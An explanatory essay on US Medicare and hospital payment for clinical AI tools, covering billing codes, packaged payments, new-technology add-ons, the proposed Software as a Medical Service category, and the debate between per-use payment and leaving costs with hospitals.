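# Who pays for safety-improving AI when its costs are not reimbursed

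## How hospitals are paid, and why an error-reducing tool can lose them money

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to support or carry out the screening, diagnosis, treatment or management of a health condition. Some products search scans for signs of stroke or cancer, while others track blood pressure between visits and propose dose changes. In the United States the buyer is usually a hospital or medical practice, and whether the purchase makes financial sense depends heavily on how insurers pay for care. A tool that prevents medical errors can save patients and insurers money but lose money for the hospital. Much of the argument over who should bear the cost concerns Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, because private insurers often follow its decisions. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) sets Medicare's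 payment rules.

In December 2026 there was still no single standard route to payment for clinical AI, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report. In November CMS had recognised a category called Software as a Medical Service (SaMS), software that supports clinical decisions by algorithmic analysis, but the agency was still asking the industry how to value some AI services. Health systems have put AI for administrative work first because its financial return is more reliable, according to a think tank that Bettelheim cites.

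### How the money reaches a hospital

Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each visit, test or procedure. Medicare pays physicians mostly this way, through a price list called the physician fee schedule. Each service on the list has a billing code, usually from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of more than 11,000 codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. CMS prices a service by giving it relative value units for the physician's work, practice expenses such as staff and equipment, and liability insurance.

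This scheme suits software poorly. In a July 2026 client alert, the law firm WSGR explained that physician work is the largest driver of payment, and much of the value of medical AI comes from reducing that work. A fully autonomous service could therefore earn very little, according to the alert. CMS has put some software under practice expenses instead, but it calculates those largely from survey data from the late 2000s, and it has historically refused to count a vendor's per-use charge as a direct cost. When it priced an AI test for diabetic eye disease, it left out a recommended $25 fee for each analysis.

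Medicare mostly pays hospitals through packaged payments, meaning a fixed amount per case or service that must cover everything the hospital uses, including software. Officials still call the whole traditional programme "fee-for-service Medicare", including these packaged payments. *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a primer from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, explains how the system works for inpatient stays. CMS starts from two base rates, which for fiscal 2026 were $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital costs. It sorts stays into 772 groups by diagnosis, procedures and complications, and gives each group a weight based on its expected cost. Leaving aside local wages and various supplements, a stay with a weight of 1 brings the hospital $7,277 and a stay with a weight of 2 brings $14,554, whatever the hospital spends. Rates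 rise a little each year, and the increase for fiscal 2027 is 2.3% (Halleman, *Medicare finalizes 2.3% hospital inpatient pay raise for 2027*, 2026).

Binkowski, Fout and colleagues (2026) reported in a presentation to MedPAC that hospitals received $104.6 billion for 6.5 million such stays in 2024, or about $16,000 a stay.

A hospital paid a fixed amount per stay has a reason to prevent complications that are expensive to treat. If a tool prevents an infection that would have cost $6,000 to treat, the hospital saves that money. But it may also lose income, because a complication can move a stay into a higher-paying group. Suppose, with invented weights, that the infection would have raised the stay's weight from 1 to 1.5. Medicare would then have paid about $3,640 more, so preventing the infection leaves the hospital only about $2,360 better off. If treatment had cost only $3,000, prevention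 would have lost the hospital about $640.

The incentive to reduce errors is even weaker for very costly stays. Once a hospital's costs for a stay exceed its payment by a set amount ($40,397 in 2026), Medicare generally covers 80% of any further costs, so the hospital bears only a fifth of them. Roughly 1,350 small rural hospitals are outside this system because Medicare pays them based on their reasonable costs.

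CMS also pays for outpatient care at fixed rates, one for each group of services. The 2026 rates summarised by the American College of Radiology (ACR) range from $88.91 to $558.25 for imaging without contrast dye, depending on the group. A hospital that adds AI to such a scan gets the same amount unless CMS has decided to pay for the software separately. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of MedPAC, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the fixed prices hospitals receive already include AI-assisted services.

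Capitation differs most from fee-for-service. The insurer pays a fixed amount per patient per period, whatever care the patient uses, so a provider that keeps its patients out of hospital keeps the money it saves. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), which grew out of a workshop of health systems, insurers, developers and officials, describes this as an incentive to manage a population's health proactively and use resources efficiently. Fee-for-service, which still accounts for most American health payment, creates the opposite incentive, because a practice paid per visit loses income when software makes some visits unnecessary.

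Medicare also attaches penalties to its packaged payments. According to MedPAC, a hospital with too many readmissions for six conditions, including heart failure and pneumonia, can lose up to 3% of its base operating payments. CMS also ranks hospitals on preventable harms such as falls and surgical infections, and the worst quarter generally lose 1% of all their Medicare inpatient payments. Based on 2024 totals, that would be about $340,000 a year for an average-sized hospital. A hospital in the middle of the ranking already avoids this penalty, so it has no penalty to reduce by improving, and one at the very bottom may improve a good deal and still lose the 1%.

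### Authorisation, coverage, code and rate

News reports often run together four different things that a developer needs. A tool can have any of them without the next.

Authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a developer sell a product as a medical device. Developers of most AI devices obtain it by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Some clinical software falls outside the legal definition of a device and needs no authorisation.

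Coverage is an insurer's decision to pay for a kind of care. According to MedPAC's *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2024), Medicare covers an item only if it belongs to a benefit category that Congress has created, no statute excludes it, and it is reasonable and necessary for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA has authorised a number of prescription digital therapeutics, which are treatments delivered by an app, including a course of cognitive behavioural therapy for irritable bowel syndrome. Traditional Medicare generally does not cover them because they fit no benefit category in the statute. Medicare can also cover a tool without paying the hospital extra, by including the tool's cost in the payment for something else.

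A billing code identifies the service on a claim. Temporary (Category III) codes let an emerging service build up a record of use, while permanent (Category I) codes require stronger clinical evidence. AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* warns that a code does not guarantee coverage, reimbursement or payment. Sources disagree on how much a code indicates about quality. The AMA describes the standard of clinical evidence for permanent codes as high, but Navathe told Penn LDI that getting a code does not depend on meeting a standard of clinical effectiveness.

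The rate is the sum that the insurer pays. Many codes have no national rate on the physician fee schedule, and Medicare's regional contractors each set their own. Examples from MedPAC, with 2024 rates, show how uneven the result can be for products that all have FDA authorisation:

| Product | What it does | Hospital outpatient rate | Physician fee schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow | Estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan | $997 | $903 |
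| LumineticsCore | Detects diabetic eye disease in retinal images | $58 | $41 |
| LiverMultiScan | Measures liver fibrosis and inflammation from MRI | $950 | No national rate |
| EchoGo Heart Failure | Detects a type of heart failure from ultrasound | $285 | No billing code |

Even a permanent billing code with a national rate does not guarantee payment from private insurers. In January 2026, Medicare began paying physicians a national rate of just over $1,000 for AI analysis of coronary artery plaque. A few weeks earlier, a radiologist who advises on billing codes had described payment for the service as "very spotty", according to *Who will pay for AI in health care?* (Palmer, 2026), published by the health news outlet STAT.

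Palmer also reported that the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices by the end of September 2025, but at the start of 2026 only three AI tools had permanent billing codes. There were more than 20 temporary codes as well. Insurers were actively paying for very few of the devices.

The FDA updated its list on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New* page. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries that month, 257 more than Palmer's figure, including 1,230 in radiology. The AMA added 10 AI-related codes to its set for 2027, bringing the total to 43. Its announcement does not separate permanent codes from temporary ones, so comparing the 43 with the earlier three would not show how much recognition has grown.

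The gap between 1,614 devices and 43 codes can overstate the problem, because a code describes a service and competing products can share one. Some devices also do not need a code, since a hospital may buy software simply because it makes the radiologists faster. Even so, most authorised tools have no payment attached to them, so somebody else has to pay. In mammography that is often the patient. Palmer found that women commonly pay $40 to $50 for an AI reading on top of the ordinary one. At RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, about half of the women offered the reading buy it, which brings the company some $30 million a year.

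### The wrong-pocket problem

*Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Parikh and Helmchen, 2022) describes software that detects a blocked large vessel on a stroke patient's brain scan and alerts specialists. Studies have associated the software with a 45% reduction in the time to treatment. A patient who is treated sooner may walk out of the hospital instead of going to a nursing home. The patient benefits most, but the family and whoever would have paid for the nursing home benefit too. The hospital has paid for the software, but its packaged payment for the stroke does not increase when the patient recovers better. Parikh and Helmchen observe more generally that AI may benefit patients in ways that never appear in a health system's savings or revenue.

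This is the wrong-pocket problem, in which the party that pays for an improvement is not the party that gains from it. PHTI doesn't use the term, but it says that returns from new technology are often delayed, uncertain and shared among parties who did not bear the costs. Delay matters because Americans change insurers, so a clinic that catches diabetic eye disease today may spare a different insurer the cost of treating it years later.

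Economists would call the benefit to patients and insurers an externality in the broad sense, an effect of a transaction on people outside it. In the textbook case, such as factory smoke, the people affected have no contract with the factory, and the usual remedies are taxes and regulation. An insurer, however, already has a contract with the hospital and pays it to treat the patients whom the tool protects. That contract determines who gets the savings, and the two parties can change it. Under capitation, much of the insurer's saving would go to the hospital instead. The patients' share of the benefit is closer to the textbook case and harder to shift to the hospital, because few patients can compare hospitals' error rates and none can easily offer to pay more for a lower one.

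A hospital may also reject a tool because its total benefit is worth less than its price. To an outsider, this looks the same as a wrong-pocket refusal, where the tool is worth its price but too much of the benefit goes to others. A vendor whose product does not sell has reason to blame the payment system, and will sometimes be right. To tell the two cases apart, one has to estimate the total benefit, whoever receives it.

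### When a hospital buys

A simple condition makes the difference explicit. The buyer purchases the tool if

aB + rN + L + S ≥ C

Here B is the tool's total benefit to everyone in a year, and a is the share of it that reaches the buyer. The payment for each use is r, and N is the number of uses. L is the liability or penalties that the buyer avoids, S is any subsidy, and C is the cost of the tool, which should include the licence and the staff time and changes in routine that the tool requires. Society gains if B exceeds C. The terms rN and S, and the penalties in L, do not appear in this second test because they only move money from one party to another.

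An invented example shows how a tool can pass society's test but fail the hospital's. The tool costs a hospital $200,000 a year. It reads 10,000 scans and prevents 20 errors that would each have done $50,000 of harm, so B is $1,000,000. Of that, $100,000 goes to the hospital, $300,000 to insurers and $600,000 to patients, in better health and wages not lost. The hospital receives no payment per use and no subsidy, and has no penalty at stake. Its share a is 0.1, so aB is $100,000. The hospital would therefore lose $100,000 by buying the tool, even though society would gain $800,000 overall.

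Society comes out ahead if the tool prevents more than four errors a year, but the hospital, which keeps only $5,000 for each, breaks even at forty. A tool that prevents three errors is a bad buy for everybody, and the hospital is right to refuse it. Between four and forty, the refusal is a wrong-pocket problem. The hospital's break-even point depends on a, the share of an error's cost that it bears, and estimates of that share differ between studies. For some errors a may even be negative, as with the infection that moved a stay into a better-paid group.

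The condition also explains the preference for administrative AI that Bettelheim reported. Suppose the same hospital could spend its $200,000 on software that saves $300,000 of its own clerical labour. The total benefit is less than a third of the safety tool's, but the hospital keeps all of it (a = 1) and comes out $100,000 ahead.

Each position in the dispute over payment changes one term:

- Those who want insurers to pay each time a tool is used would raise r. In the example, $10 a scan closes the gap.
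- Those who would leave the cost with hospitals keep r at zero and count on the pressure this puts on vendors to bring down C. The hospital buys once the price falls to $100,000.
- Payment for results raises a, by giving the hospital a larger part of what it saves others.
- A legal requirement to use safety tools works through L, since a hospital that goes without one then faces a penalty or a lawsuit. A grant raises S.

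Each of these changes has a different weakness. The term rN does not depend on B, so a payment of $20 a scan would cover the whole cost of a tool that prevented no errors. Raising a avoids this problem, but how far it rises depends on how many of the hospital's patients the new contract covers. PHTI points out that most providers deal with several insurers, each with its own rules, and cannot practically redesign care for only some of their patients. Under capitation contracts, the hospital in the example would keep the insurers' saving on the patients covered. It would need a third of its patients under such contracts to break even, assuming that errors are spread evenly across all its patients.

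The same condition applies when an AI developer buys a check on its own system. Verification checks whether a specific claim about an AI system is true. Monitoring tracks how the system performs in use, which matters in medicine because the FDA's rules are based on judging a device at one point in time, while AI devices are expected to change. Assurance is evaluation and audit that give customers, insurers, regulators and the public justified confidence in an AI system or its developer. Because that confidence goes to others, a is below 1 from the start when the developer pays for the audit.

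## The case for paying each time the tool is used

The hospital in the example turned down a tool worth $1,000,000 a year because buying it would have lost the hospital $100,000. The most direct remedy is for insurers to pay the hospital each time it uses the tool. AdvaMed, the main trade association of American device makers, wants Medicare to do this, and so does an industry group called the AI Healthcare Coalition. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, introduced a bill to write it into law.

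The Health Tech Investment Act would place services that rely on FDA-authorised AI devices in Medicare's outpatient payment groups for new technology. For at least five years, hospitals would receive a separate payment for each use while CMS collected the data it needs to set a lasting rate. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee and has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

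### The argument

Set out as premises, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Some clinical AI tools prevent harm worth more than the tools cost.
2. A hospital's packaged payments do not rise when it buys such a tool.
3. Hospitals with thin margins will not buy tools that lose them money.
4. So patients at those hospitals go without tools that are worth having.
5. A separate payment for each use would cover the cost, so Medicare should make one.

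The second premise is close to true for early buyers of a tool, but it needs a qualification. CMS recalculates the weights for inpatient stays every year from hospitals' own claims and cost reports, so a tool that most hospitals buy will eventually affect the rates. The process is slow, though. For fiscal 2027, CMS used claims from fiscal 2025 and cost reports from fiscal 2024, according to *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, a digest of the new inpatient rule. CMS also estimates costs in 19 categories, such as intensive care and CT scans, none of which is for software. The first hospital to buy a tool pays the whole price and barely changes the national average. Recalculation also redistributes money among types of stay without adding to the total.

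Thin margins matter less than the third premise suggests. A hospital that is short of money still has good reason to buy software that pays for itself, but it can't absorb a loss for its patients' sake, as a richer hospital might. The premise therefore applies only to tools with a wrong-pocket problem, where the hospital pays and others benefit. The argument doesn't support paying for tools that are worth less than their price, so the first premise has to be that the tools are worth their price, not just that they are useful.

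Supporters can also argue that a predictable payment for each use would change which new products investors fund, as well as which tools hospitals buy. Medicare's decisions influence what private insurers cover, and therefore which clinical software reaches the market (Palmer, 2026, *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software*, STAT). If hospitals can recover the cost of administrative AI but not of safety tools, developers have reason to build administrative AI.

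Most of the dispute is over the last step of the argument. MedPAC warns that separate payment may lead to overuse, and experience with mammography software and stroke tools provides evidence about whether the money reaches patients who benefit. Someone could accept all four premises and still prefer another remedy, such as a subsidy or a payment for results.

### From billing code to payment

Medicare already pays separately for some clinical AI through several routes, most of which start with a CPT code. A developer with a new kind of service usually begins with a temporary code, which expires after five years unless the AMA renews it or replaces it with a permanent one. The AMA also classifies AI services by whether they assist a physician's work, augment it, or operate autonomously. Palmer reports that an AMA committee has discussed a separate coding framework for AI, tentatively called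 Clinically Meaningful Algorithmic Analyses.

Once a code exists, CMS assigns it a status indicator, which determines how hospital outpatient departments are paid for the service. According to ACR, N means that the payment for another service already includes this one. Q1 means that the hospital receives a separate payment only under certain conditions. S means that the hospital always receives a separate payment, with no discount when it bills for several services together. A code marked S also goes into a payment group, which sets the amount.

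QTscan, a breast ultrasound device, is not AI software, but it took the same route and shows how much depends on this decision. Its temporary code took effect in October 2026, and CMS had at first declined to pay for it. Hall (2026) reports in *CMS Reverses Decision and Issues New Outpatient CPT Code for Ultrasound-Based QTscan* that the agency reversed itself in the final outpatient rule for 2027, marking the code S and placing it in a group for simple imaging. In July CMS had proposed a 2027 rate of $118.46 for that group. A temporary code can therefore bring in money, provided that CMS assigns it to a group and gives it the right letter.

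CMS forms its ordinary outpatient groups from services that are clinically similar and cost about the same. It places services with too little billing history in separate New Technology groups, which are bands defined only by cost. CMS estimates what a service costs a hospital, finds the band that contains the estimate, and pays an amount near the middle of that band. In one example from ACR, a radiotherapy planning service had a median cost of $1,601, and CMS proposed a band that pays $1,650.50. The method is convenient for software because a service does not need to resemble the others in its band.

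The method still needs a cost estimate, which is the difficult part for software. Palmer notes that some hospitals pay a vendor for every analysis while others buy a subscription, so the same product can have very different costs per use.

### Software as a Medical Service

In July 2026 CMS proposed a separate category for clinical software, called Software as a Medical Service, which would exclude billing systems and ordinary hospital IT. CMS had previously called clinical software "software as a service", a term the technology industry uses for any program that customers rent over the internet.

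The proposal listed 36 billing codes as SaMS, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026). They include codes for software that reads retinal images, estimates fracture risk or measures structures in brain scans. CMS proposed moving 21 codes that were already paid separately in ordinary clinical groups to New Technology groups, at roughly their 2026 rates. A new status indicator, O1, would mark separately paid software. As with status indicator S, hospitals would receive full payment even when they billed for other services on the same day.

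Palmer reports that the rates would run from $21 to $900 per use, including those for six services already in New Technology groups. Individual payments would change little. In ACR's example, the payment for software that builds a three-dimensional model of a patient's anatomy before surgery would be $150.50 in 2027, compared with $146.93 if the software stayed in its old group. Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, told Palmer that the proposal did not expand payment for AI. CMS also made no change for software that it already packaged into other payments, such as computer-aided detection for mammograms.

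The industry was more concerned that CMS, in making the proposal, also asked whether to pay less for software when a hospital bills for it alongside another service. When Medicare discounts multiple surgical procedures, it pays for the most expensive in full and for the others at half the usual rate. Under the same rule, a hospital would receive $450 for a $900 analysis billed with a more expensive procedure. Since clinical algorithms nearly always analyse a scan or test that the hospital also bills for, the discount could apply to most of them. Cybil Roehrenbeck, who directs the AI Healthcare Coalition, told Palmer that the group would "strongly oppose" such an approach.

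A discount makes sense for the hospital's labour costs but is a poor fit for the software licence. When a surgeon performs two operations in one session, the second costs less because the patient is already under anaesthetic. Software may similarly share some costs with the scan, such as the time of the staff who handle the images. But the vendor's fee is not shared, so if a hospital pays $600 for each analysis, a payment of $450 leaves it with a loss whatever else it bills that day.

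CMS also proposed to treat algorithms that analyse laboratory data as software instead of as laboratory tests. The proposal would move 10 codes to New Technology groups, with outpatient payments from $401 for an analysis of cancer gene expression to $15,000 for one that searches a patient's genes for disease-causing mutations. CMS has paid for these products under the laboratory fee schedule, where higher spending on one test does not force cuts elsewhere. The physician fee schedule is budget-neutral, so money for a new service has to come out of payments for other services. Annie Scrimenti, a consultant who used to direct policy for an association of molecular pathologists, told Palmer that some AI-only products may have been priced too high. She also asked who would validate these algorithms if the rules for clinical laboratories no longer applied to them.

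CMS issued the final outpatient rule in the first week of November. *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) described a smaller general increase than the agency had proposed. *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027* (Halleman, 2026) concentrated on drug payments and on equalising rates between hospitals and doctors' offices. Bettelheim's report that CMS recognised the SaMS category in November shows that the category survived, but not whether CMS adopted the 21 moves, the O1 label or the July rates unchanged, or how it answered its own question about discounts.

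Even the July version was an interim policy for 2027 only. CMS said it was working towards a payment method that takes account of patient outcomes.

### Coronary plaque analysis

Coronary plaque analysis is one of the few AI services with a permanent billing code, and its price depends heavily on the method Medicare uses to set it. The software measures fatty deposits in the walls of the heart's arteries from a CT scan. A cardiologist can use the measurements to judge a patient's risk of a heart attack.

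The service first had temporary codes. Medicare's regional contractors usually set the price for such codes in doctors' offices, and they have sometimes based software rates on what practices pay the vendor. When the service received a permanent code, it also received a national physician rate of just over $1,000. In hospital outpatient departments, the service is in a New Technology group, and Palmer's range for outpatient software, which includes this service, goes up to $900.

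The office and hospital rates differ partly because they cover different things. In a doctor's office, the full rate on the physician fee schedule covers both the analysis and the physician's interpretation of it. The hospital rate covers only the hospital's costs, and the physician bills Medicare separately for the interpretation. This would normally make the office rate higher.

It cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern was reversed in 2024 for HeartFlow's blood-flow analysis, which uses the same kind of scan but had a higher rate in hospitals. The two payment systems estimate costs independently. Neither bases its price on how many heart attacks the analysis prevents, so neither price indicates what the analysis is worth to patients.

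The outpatient price also responds slowly to evidence about costs. CMS ordinarily moves a service to a different payment band as hospitals' claims show what it costs them. For 2027, however, it proposed to keep software already in New Technology groups where it was "rather than assigning payment rates based on current claims data", ACR reports. This would give developers a stable price, but if hospitals now pay less for the software than they used to, Medicare would keep paying the old price for at least another year.

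The rate also affects what patients pay. Medicare generally charges them 20% of the bill for physician and outpatient services, so a $1,000 analysis costs the patient, or a supplementary insurer, about $200. When a hospital absorbs the cost of the software, the patient receives no extra bill.

### Aidoc and the inpatient add-on

For inpatient stays the main route is the new technology add-on payment (NTAP), a temporary supplement for cases that use an approved new technology. It usually lasts two to three years, until the technology's costs have had time to enter the ordinary rates. The amount is

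add-on = 65% × the smaller of (the cost of the technology) and (the cost of the stay − the packaged payment)

If the stay costs the hospital less than its packaged payment, there is no add-on.

In October 2026 Medicare began making this payment for BriefCase-Triage, a product of Aidoc, which sells software for reading scans. BriefCase-Triage analyses CT images of the abdomen and pelvis for a range of urgent conditions and alerts staff to suspected cases. According to the *Detailed Summary*, CMS set the maximum add-on at $137.53, which is 65% of the technology's average cost and implies an average of about $212 per case.

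For a stay with a weight of 1, the packaged payment was $7,277 at the 2026 base rates. If the stay costs the hospital $7,200, including the software, the add-on is zero. If it costs $7,377, the excess is $100 and the add-on is $65. The hospital gets the full $137.53 only when the excess reaches about $212, and it still has to cover the remaining $74. On average, therefore, the add-on reduces the hospital's loss on the software but doesn't eliminate it.

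The $212 is less reliable than it looks because hospitals often buy triage software by subscription, and the cost per case depends on how the subscription is divided. The usual method is to divide what subscribers pay by the number of cases in which they use the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical hospital pays $200,000 a year and uses the software in 1,000 inpatient stays. The cost per case is $200 and the maximum add-on is $130. If the software also scans 9,000 patients who are never admitted, and the calculation includes them, the cost per case drops to $20 and the maximum add-on to $13, even though the product and its price are the same.

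Using an average also sets the same maximum payment per stay for busy and quiet hospitals. At $130 per stay, a hospital that used the software in 3,000 stays could collect up to $390,000 on a $200,000 subscription, if every stay qualified for the full amount. A hospital with 500 stays could recover at most $65,000. Use tends to grow after a hospital installs a product, so a maximum based on a vendor's early customers will probably become too generous.

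CMS has acknowledged the problem since its rule for fiscal 2021. In the latest round, it asked the public whether it should recalculate the cost each year from the newest subscriber data. After receiving comments, it said it would keep considering the matter, so there is still no settled method.

### Why CMS closed the breakthrough route

Aidoc's application was among the last to use an easier route to an NTAP. Normally a developer must show that its technology is new, costly relative to the packaged payment, and a substantial improvement in diagnosis or treatment over what is already available. Since fiscal 2021, developers of products that the FDA had designated as breakthrough devices had only needed to show that the technology was costly, because the designation served as a proxy for newness and clinical benefit (California Hospital Association, 2026).

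The FDA, however, grants the designation to speed up the development and review of promising devices, and can do so before anybody knows how well they work. Even when it later authorises a device, the agency does not assess whether the device improves on existing care enough to justify a Medicare supplement. CMS said that its evaluation of these applications had been too limited, and that every technology should have to demonstrate a substantial improvement for Medicare patients.

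Rising spending may have added to the pressure. For fiscal 2027, CMS received 32 applications for add-on payments through the easier route and 15 through the ordinary one. It expects spending on these payments to rise by about $779 million that year, mainly because of new approvals. A growing number of breakthrough devices use AI, according to Palmer.

CMS therefore closed the route in the inpatient rule of 31 July 2026, starting with applications for fiscal 2028. Cardiologists were among those who had objected, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Approval through the old route was not automatic. Of the 11 cardiovascular applications in its last round, CMS approved seven and denied one, and the applicants withdrew the other three.

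Outpatient care had a similar shortcut. Hospitals can receive a temporary "pass-through" payment for a new device on top of the usual outpatient rate, and breakthrough devices could qualify for it without proof of substantial improvement. CMS proposed to end this shortcut too, and according to the *Detailed Summary* it did so in the same July rule. Developers now need evidence of clinical benefit for both supplements, but not to enter a New Technology group, where the main consideration is still the service's cost.

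### What a payment per scan does to the example

The tool in the example costs the hospital $200,000 a year and, if it works, saves the hospital $100,000 and insurers $300,000. Suppose insurers pay $50 for each of its 10,000 scans, or $500,000 a year. The hospital then gains $400,000 if the tool works and $300,000 even if it prevents nothing. Insurers lose $200,000 if the tool works and $500,000 if it prevents nothing.

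The table compares this with two lower rates, leaving aside what patients pay towards each scan.

| Payment per scan | Hospital, if the tool works | Hospital, if it prevents nothing | Insurers, if the tool works | Insurers, if it prevents nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | −$100,000 | +$200,000 | −$100,000 |
| $18 | +$80,000 | −$20,000 | +$120,000 | −$180,000 |
| $50 | +$400,000 | +$300,000 | −$200,000 | −$500,000 |

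At every payment rate, the hospital is $100,000 better off with a tool that works than with one that doesn't. But at $50 per use, the hospital makes money either way, so it can buy a tool without finding out whether it works.

Supporters can reasonably answer that a tool that works may be worth paying for even if insurers lose $200,000 on it. People buy health insurance to get care, and insurers pay for hip replacements without expecting to save money on them. Here the $200,000 helps to secure a benefit worth $600,000 to patients, and society comes out $800,000 ahead. The answer fails only for the tool that prevents nothing, because society loses the $200,000 that the tool costs and insurers pay the hospital $300,000 on top of that cost.

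Supporters can offer a lower rate for that case. The tool is worth its cost to society if it prevents at least four errors a year. Preventing four saves the hospital $20,000, and a payment of $18 a scan covers the other $180,000 of the tool's cost. At that rate, the hospital also needs the tool to prevent at least four errors a year to recover its costs.

But $18 is right only for this hospital. One with 20,000 scans and the same subscription would need $9, so at $18 it would profit even from a useless tool. One with 5,000 scans would need $36, so at $18 it would refuse a tool that prevented 10 errors a year, even though preventing them would be worth $500,000. A single national rate can therefore be too high for some hospitals and too low for others. If vendors charged by the scan, each hospital's cost would depend on its use, and one rate would suit them all much better. CMS is wary of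 that arrangement too, because a fee for each use can encourage hospitals to use the software more than they need to, as Discoveries in Health Policy points out.

Evidence requirements deal with useless tools more directly. If CMS paid only for tools that had demonstrated a substantial clinical improvement, the worst outcome in the table would become less likely. The end of the breakthrough route moves the add-on payment in this direction, and supporters of separate payment could accept the same test for New Technology groups. This requirement would not lower an excessive price or guarantee that a tool that worked in a trial would work as well in a particular hospital. Small developers would also object, with some reason, that they cannot afford large trials before they have revenue.

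A time limit is the usual compromise, because it lets a developer earn money while it collects evidence. The NTAP works this way and normally ends within three years. The Health Tech Investment Act sets a minimum of five years, which protects developers from an early cut but gives Medicare no date by which they must prove that a product works. Billing data from this period would show how often hospitals used a tool and what they charged for it. Medicare would have to make payment conditional on a study to find out whether patients went to intensive care less often or lived longer.

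## The case for leaving the cost with hospitals

MedPAC wants CMS to keep clinical software in packaged payments wherever it can, so that hospitals buy tools with money they could have spent on something else. Ateev Mehrotra, a health policy researcher at Brown University, goes further and treats a hospital's decision whether to buy a tool as evidence of what the tool is worth. Medicare's difficulty in pricing software strengthens both positions.

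### MedPAC's argument for packaging

Under a packaged payment, a hospital can buy software, pay a second radiologist to check difficult scans, or do neither, and it keeps any money left over. In its 2024 chapter on medical software, MedPAC argues that this leads hospitals to choose what works best in their own operations, given the technology and contracts they already have. Packaged payment also puts pressure on vendors to lower their prices. If two products do the same job and one costs $80,000 a year less, a hospital that picks the cheaper one keeps the difference.

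MedPAC believes separate payment weakens this competition and can lead to overuse. It also moves the cost from hospitals to Medicare, patients and taxpayers. MedPAC (2025) repeated these objections in a letter on outpatient payment. In a letter on the physician fee schedule, MedPAC (2025) extended them to doctors' offices and warned that spending could grow as the FDA authorises more products. Packaging is harder there because the fee schedule generally pays for each service separately.

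The claim about competition depends on how Medicare sets the separate rate. If CMS paid $50 for any product under a shared billing code, a hospital would still gain by choosing a $20 product over a $40 one. That incentive disappears when each product has its own code and a rate that follows its price, since a more expensive product then brings in a larger payment. Even under a shared code, though, the money is available only for software, so the hospital has less reason to consider whether a second human reader would prevent more errors at the same cost.

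MedPAC points to skin substitutes, tissue products that clinicians apply to chronic wounds. Medicare paid doctors' offices separately for most of these products, at each product's average sales price plus 6%, but in hospital outpatient departments it included them in the payment for the procedure. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes outside inpatient care rose from $250 million in 2019 to $10 billion in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from doctors' offices and similar settings, while spending in hospital outpatient departments did not grow significantly.

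This is a good comparison because the insurer and the type of product were the same but the payment method differed. However, it only partly applies to software. A 6% margin is worth more on an expensive product, so doctors had a direct reason to prefer high prices. In contrast, the payment for a New Technology group is the same no matter what a particular hospital spent. The closest parallel is software that has its own code and a rate based on what its vendor charges.

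Figures for software itself are less alarming, though they are now four years old. According to MedPAC, hospitals could bill separately for seven outpatient software services in 2022. Four of them were not used that year, and only HeartFlow's blood-flow analysis was used substantially, with 8,665 uses and $8.4 million in spending. Inpatient spending was higher. ContaCT, which alerts specialists to suspected strokes, was used 98,000 times in fiscal 2022 and brought hospitals $72.4 million in add-on payments. These figures don't show how many uses were unnecessary, so overuse of clinical AI is a prediction based on incentives and the history of other products.

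MedPAC wants CMS to package software only "as long as beneficiaries' access is not adversely affected". That is a large exception, because patients lose access whenever a hospital turns down a worthwhile tool for lack of payment. MedPAC doesn't say how to tell when this has happened.

In August 2026, MedPAC (2026) supported, as an interim step, CMS's plan to pay separately for SaMS in 2027. It reasoned that putting software in its own payment groups would make its cost to hospitals clearer. For the longer term, it asked CMS to consider evidence of each product's effect on patients. In a June letter supporting the end of the breakthrough route, MedPAC (2026) restated its view that Medicare should not pay more for technology without proof of better outcomes. It also repeated an earlier warning that basing payment on a technology's cost encourages manufacturers and hospitals to raise their prices.

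### The price of one more scan

CMS knows how to price things that hospitals use up or wear out, such as swabs and CT scanners. Software is different because most of the spending comes before the first sale. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, list computing, data and large sales teams among developers' main costs. Once a product exists, running it on one more scan costs almost nothing. If F is the developer's fixed cost, N the number of uses and c the small cost of running the software once, then

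average cost per use = F/N + c

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fixed cost F is $20 million and the cost per use c is 10 cents. The average cost is $20.10 at one million uses and $2.10 at ten million. A rate that covers the developer's costs in the first year may be nearly ten times too high a few years later. CMS can't avoid the problem by forecasting the number of uses, N, because N depends partly on the rate CMS sets.

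The way a vendor charges also affects how much hospitals use the software. Jain and colleagues point out that charging per use gives the vendor a reason to promote more use, while the customer may limit use arbitrarily to control costs. A subscription removes the customer's reason to hold back, since each additional scan is free. If Medicare then pays the hospital $50 per scan, nearly all of that is profit. Overuse is therefore most worrying when a hospital buys by subscription and bills per use.

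Palmer reports that Medicare's payment methods for AI have "largely relied on vendors' own valuation of their software". This can become circular, because a hospital will pay a vendor up to roughly what Medicare pays the hospital. The vendor can therefore charge close to that amount, and its price then serves as evidence of the hospital's cost.

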